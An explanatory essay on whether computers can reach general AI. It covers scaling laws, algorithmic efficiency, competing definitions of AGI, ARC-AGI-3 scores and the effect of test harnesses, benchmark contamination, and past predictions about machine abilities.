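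Tools can matter even more on particular tasks. A model that gets 90% of digits right will usually fail to multiply two long numbers unaided, but if it can write and run a one-line program, it will get the product exactly right.

OpenAI's models are the clearest example of the change in method. Earlier GPT models each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ operations. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests.

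Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more computing for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5 is evidence that a better model doesn't need a bigger final run, but not that progress had become cheap. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for its next flagship model, once it had worked out how to make productive use of more spending on post-training.

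Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the gain would be a factor of

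2^(36/14) ≈ 6 at the slow end,
2^(36/8) ≈ 23 at the central estimate, and
2^(36/5) ≈ 147 at the fast end.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, which is slower than any of these. Estimates are hard to pin down partly because some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so the measured rate depends on model size. But even at the slowest rate, what a model could do with a given parameter count or amount of compute in 2023 is a poor guide to what one can do with the same amount in 2026.

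### Trends within one family

Size still has an effect. The evidence for scaling is strongest among models that one company builds by the same method at about the same time, because other things stay nearly the same. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses them as a natural experiment. Methods had little time to improve, so the difference in results should mostly reflect the difference in training compute. The larger models did better along a fairly regular trend.

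The blog then used the trend to calculate how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given about ten times as much compute in the first phase of training. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better. This is a single comparison, and it assumes that a trend from Meta's models also holds for OpenAI's. Still, it is a reason to doubt that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because scaling had stopped working. It may have disappointed them because ten times the compute produces only a moderate improvement. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

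The record is better still for prediction error. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that it followed smooth trends, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Chinchilla was itself a successful extrapolation, since it had over four times as many parameters as the largest models Hoffmann's group used for their fit. So a company that plans to train a model by its usual method with ten times the compute can estimate the prediction error fairly accurately in advance. It can also expect the model to do better on most tasks, though it can't predict which ones.

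### "Scaling will reach general AI"

The argument that scaling will lead to general AI needs more than these trends. It can be put as follows:

1. Loss falls as developers add parameters and text.
2. It will go on falling in the same way for as long as they add more.
3. Some loss that they can afford to reach is low enough for general AI.
4. So scaling will reach general AI.

Premise 1 has strong support. Premise 2 extrapolates beyond the tested range, and similar extrapolations have been wrong before. Kaplan and colleagues' curves were smooth, but their advice to put most of any extra compute into larger models was wrong. The industry followed it and built models like Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces the mistake to the researchers' reliance on early stages of training, before the models had settled.

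Even if the curve continues, the compute needed for further gains rises quickly. On Hoffmann's constants, halving the error from too few parameters takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the error from too little text takes about twelve times as much text. Doing both would multiply the training compute by about 90, or by about 50 on Epoch AI's refit. The next halving would multiply it by the same factor again, and the supply of human writing is finite. Developers can use artificial text or better methods instead, but then they are no longer extrapolating the same curve.

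Premise 3 has the least support, because nobody knows what loss would be enough for general AI, and the formula doesn't specify one. There is no evidence that 1.80 or 1.75, for example, would be enough, and a loss on text doesn't measure whether a robot can turn a patient in bed. E doesn't provide a threshold, since it is only the value at which a fitted curve levels off for one kind of model and one collection of text. Test scores don't provide a clear threshold either, because testing companies keep replacing easy tests with harder ones, and a high score may not show general ability.

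General AI may still come from scaling. The trends make it reasonable to expect more capable models from more compute, and anyone who predicted in 2020 that larger models would remain useless was wrong. But the trends don't justify giving a date for general AI or assuming that it is the next step in the trend.

### "Scaling has failed, so computation cannot"

Sceptics of general AI sometimes reason the other way. They note that GPT-4.5 was huge and disappointing, that GPT-5 used less training compute, and that journalists declared scaling dead, and they conclude that computers have reached their limit.

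As far as anyone can tell from the Llama trend, GPT-4.5 was about as good as its compute predicted. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because it had found a more efficient way to improve its models, which doesn't show that using more compute would have failed. Since then, the open-weight model with the most parameters in the table has also ranked highest.

If adding parameters and text stopped improving models, that would seriously weaken the case for reaching general AI with larger versions of current models, but it would be much weaker evidence against reaching it with other programs. The methods that improved GLM-5.3 without adding parameters are also computation, since post-training adjusts numbers by a fixed procedure and a longer chain of reasoning is more arithmetic. If those methods succeed where larger models fail, the limit was in one way of using computers.

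The scaling formula can't give a reason that applies to every program, because its constants describe particular models trained in a particular way and change when the training method changes.

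## What working systems show

A general AI running on a computer would prove that one is possible. Nobody would have to explain how it worked or find the flaw in Lucas's argument, because a single example would disprove the claim that no program can be a general AI. Mathematicians often prove that something exists in the same way. For instance, they can prove that there is an even prime by giving the number 2, which anyone can easily check.

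A general AI would be much harder to check, because nobody can try every task that people can do. It would also have to work without hidden human help. The chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770 beat many opponents, but a strong human player sat inside the cabinet.

Narrower claims are easier to refute. If someone says that no computer will ever do a particular task, one computer that does it proves them wrong, even if it can do nothing else.

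### Which system would be an example

OpenAI has long defined general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google has a less demanding standard. He told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that general AI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

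| Standard | Who proposes it | What an example would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, at any level of skill | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of requests, even if it handles many of them badly |
| Human cognitive skills | *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% on a scale adapted from human intelligence testing |
| Economic work | OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work |
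| Efficient learning | ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person |
| Internal organisation | Subasioglu and Subasioglu | Have the required parts, whatever it scores |

Today's language models clearly meet the standard of breadth, so by that standard general AI already exists, and so is possible. But this doesn't refute the claim that a computer can never match a brain, since a system can be broad and still do most things worse than people.

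### Majumdar's theorems about generality

Majumdar argues that no such list of standards can give an absolute verdict on whether a system is a general AI. In his January 2026 preprint, a general AI must meet nine requirements, including succeeding at most tasks, learning quickly, combining skills, coping with small changes and judging its own chances of success. Whether a system meets them depends on the mix of tasks, the scoring and the resources allowed.

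A system's generality is relative to the tasks it is given, because a system that does one task well and another badly will pass if every task is of the first kind and fail if every task is of the second. The same is true of people. A brilliant surgeon who knows no Finnish would fail if all the work were translating Finnish.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a general AI stop being one. His proof doesn't establish this. Suppose a system fails at a fraction f of tasks and the definition tolerates a fraction δ. If a share η of the tasks is replaced with one that the system always fails, its failure rate becomes

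(1 − η)f + η,

which is above δ only if η > (δ − f)/(1 − f). For a system that fails 1% of the time under a definition that tolerates 5%, about 4% of the tasks would have to change. Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through a tiny change.

His best-known result is that there is no certifier, meaning a program that takes the code of any system and always answers correctly whether that system is a general AI. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a system is a general AI depends on what it does, and some systems qualify while others don't.

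The proof assumes that at least one possible system is a general AI. If none were, a program that always answered "no" would be a perfect certifier. The theorem therefore can't support the claim that general AI is impossible. The proof also has a gap, because Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester could in principle run the system on every task and add up the results.

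Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't rule out ordinary testing, because a tester has to judge only one system, while a certifier must be right about every system anyone could write. Suppose testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from the mix they care about and the system succeeds at 950. Its true success rate on that mix is then very probably between 93.6% and 96.4%, and testers can work this out without reading its code. Majumdar proves that no number of tests can settle the question for every possible mix of tasks at once, but testers can still choose one mix and test for that.

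### Games without instructions

The tasks in such a test should be new to the system. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games that its designers made for this purpose. ARC-AGI-3 succeeds the visual puzzles that Holloway cited against general AI. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, and they deliberately made the private games harder and unlike the public ones.

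A system earns credit for a level only if it completes it, and the credit depends on how many actions it needed. If a typical successful person took h actions and the system took a, the score is

(h/a)²,

with a cap for systems that do much better than people. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and testers stop the system once it has used five times as many actions as the person.

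Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. So the claim that humans "solve 100%" of the games doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have failed the great majority of them.

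In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and with it Astra had to select which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed the history when it grew long.

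ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

Other companies caught up quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Many cheaper or open models still scored below 6%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so some of these gaps may come from the harness.

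### Whether the harness should count

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

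A poor set-up can also hide a system's ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

The choice of harness matters for comparing models, but much less for judging what computers can do. A model and its harness together are a program, and the claim that general AI is possible is about programs. A harness would spoil the example if it contained a person's solution, as von Kempelen's cabinet contained a human player. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers wrote after studying a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter has no instructions about particular games, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

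Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the company used the public games, the higher score means little, because ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

Astra's efficiency also depends on what you measure. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learned each game in fewer moves than a person, but at roughly twenty times the price and after far more training than any person gets. ARC Prize's definition requires human efficiency but doesn't specify whether moves, price or training matters most.

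ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. But the result refutes the view that no program could work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do.

### Landgrebe and Smith's prediction

Landgrebe and Smith predicted in October 2026 that machines would fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

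This was already false if taken literally. Current language models can alphabetize a list of twenty words picked at random from the 10,000 most common. There are 10⁸⁰ such lists, so the one picked is almost certainly absent from the training material.

Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean unfamiliar kinds of task, and ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer test of that. They could reply that OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of similar games generated from the public ones. Outsiders can't rule this out, although the differences between the public and private games should limit how much it would help. They could also reply that a game with fixed rules isn't the kind of changing environment their non-ergodicity argument concerns. That is fair, but they would then be predicting failure only in open-ended settings, and would need to specify those settings beforehand. Otherwise they could call any task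 familiar once a machine succeeds at it.

As evidence that machines already fail, skeptics cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, which found that reasoning models broke down on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the puzzles grew. Moving a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. Because the puzzle and its solution are in many textbooks, the failure suggests that the models had trouble with long, exact sequences, which is a real weakness but not the one the skeptics describe.

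Landgrebe and Smith also make their prediction hard to test. They say machines will fail on tests that use constantly renewed material and that developers can't optimise for. But a few paragraphs earlier, they are confident that any test of reliability will become a target for optimisation. If they are right, the tests their prediction relies on can't be designed, so no result could count against it.

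### Unsolved problems and open-ended research

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of whether a system can do something new, because there is no published answer to memorise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose answers the setters already know. In a run with a fixed budget, however, AI solved only two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

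Two out of 68 is about 3%, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and most people couldn't solve any of them. Two correct proofs are enough to refute the claim that a computer can only repeat what people have already worked out. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. If the proof is correct, it is another counterexample.

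Others can check a mathematical proof line by line, but in most research someone has to judge which experiments are worth running and whether the results support the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both results.

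This is evidence that the agents lacked the judgement the work required, though there were only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to satisfy. The study also came out in July 2026, before Astra, so it is very little evidence of what later programs could do.

Reports from users show a similar gap between test results and everyday work. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops. It scored 53 on a test of coding agents, the same as its predecessor. In the newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi judged the model more intelligent but in many ways less useful. The complaints and thezvi's judgment are impressions rather than measurements, but an employer who wants a month of work done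 would have good reason to care about them.

### Why a high score can mislead

Sometimes a system does well on a test because it has seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment in which Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the missing option. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer, but it doesn't reveal which wrong answer an examiner happened to write.

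A system can also train on near-copies of a test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, over and over. The paper suggests that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, by accident or on purpose. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when tested, wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the testers hadn't mentioned the codes or the name of the test.

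With such preparation, even a much smaller model can score well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test. Training and testing together took little more than four hours on one chip. Some far larger language models score about the same, but the small network can't write a letter. Its score may therefore be evidence of specialised practice, even if a similar score is evidence of broad ability in another system.

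Companies can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith quote, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. If a company tests twenty equally good versions and luck typically moves each score by ten points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

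The tests can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and companies used it for years to advertise their models' programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting the scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected programs that worked. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

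Landgrebe and Smith take this to mean that the test overstated ability. Memorised solutions raise a score, but it also falls when tests reject working programs. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would have scored only 83.6%. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but not clear evidence that they were too high.

Landgrebe and Smith also mention SWE-bench Pro, a replacement that draws partly on private code. Leading models scored about 23% on it at first, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. They acknowledge that the new problems were longer and harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

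They write that the flaws in SWE-bench Verified mean the test can't establish that models have the ability, but don't show that models lack it. They also accept that models still make measurable progress on tests that are harder to contaminate. They are right, so their case for impossibility has to rest on their argument about complex systems.

### Predictions that failed

People who expect computers to reach general AI often cite tasks that machines were never supposed to do. A favourite example is chess, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus discussed in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that good players rely on a vague sense of the whole board, which draws their attention to the promising parts, and not on counting out moves alone. He saw no sign that programs could acquire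 such a sense.

In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. His critics were delighted, but he protested that he had described the programs of the time and had never said that no computer would play well. That is a fair reading of the sentence about amateur chess, though his argument encouraged people to expect little progress. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but a machine could win by playing differently.

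The optimists' predictions at the time were no more accurate. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess milestone came about three decades later than they predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

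Comparing the two sides' records on such predictions would be unfair to the sceptics, because a prediction that machines will *never* do something can fail on a particular day but has no date on which it succeeds. Imagine twenty such predictions, of which ten are true. After fifty years, machines might have refuted six, leaving fourteen open. The record would then be six failures and no successes, even though half the predictions were right.

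The failed predictions that computers would never do some task support Turing's suspicion that people judge all machines by the ones they have seen. ARC Prize's mistaken guess about efficiency is a recent example, from people who had studied the matter for years. So a claim that a task is beyond all computers deserves little weight if it comes without an argument. But these failures don't refute an argument such as van Rooij and colleagues', which has to be judged on its premises.

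Counting predictions with dates is fairer, because they can come true as well as fail. Simon's failures are good reason to distrust confident dates, including present ones. They are weak evidence against general AI itself, since a computer did win at chess thirty years after his deadline.

### Who says general AI has arrived

According to Musser, OpenAI said when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that general AI may have arrived or be imminent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said in 2023 that it was here, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues agree that it exists.

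Under OpenAI's definition, the evidence would have to come from how well systems perform at work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the game scores do not show whether Astra meets that standard, and that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Even a high GDPval score would cover only tasks that someone can write down and grade. The evidence would be more convincing if businesses in many industries gave whole jobs to such systems and got better results than they got from people.

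Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of general AI before companies took it up, thinks today's systems don't qualify. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. A small system that learned from a modest amount of text might change his mind, but more high scores from enormous models wouldn't. His standard is much stricter than matching people, so a system could fail to meet it and still do everything a person can.

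Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself. This too is a demanding comparison, since most people can't do what Goertzel can. He also finds that it lacks a creative spark. To make that complaint testable, he would have to say what kind of discovery or invention would count as creative, ideally before a machine produces one.

Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether general AI exists, because Bach cares about how a system learns and Agüera y Arcas about how many things it can do. Further testing can't settle that disagreement, but it can show whether a given system does most paid work better than people. So far, nobody has published evidence that any system does.
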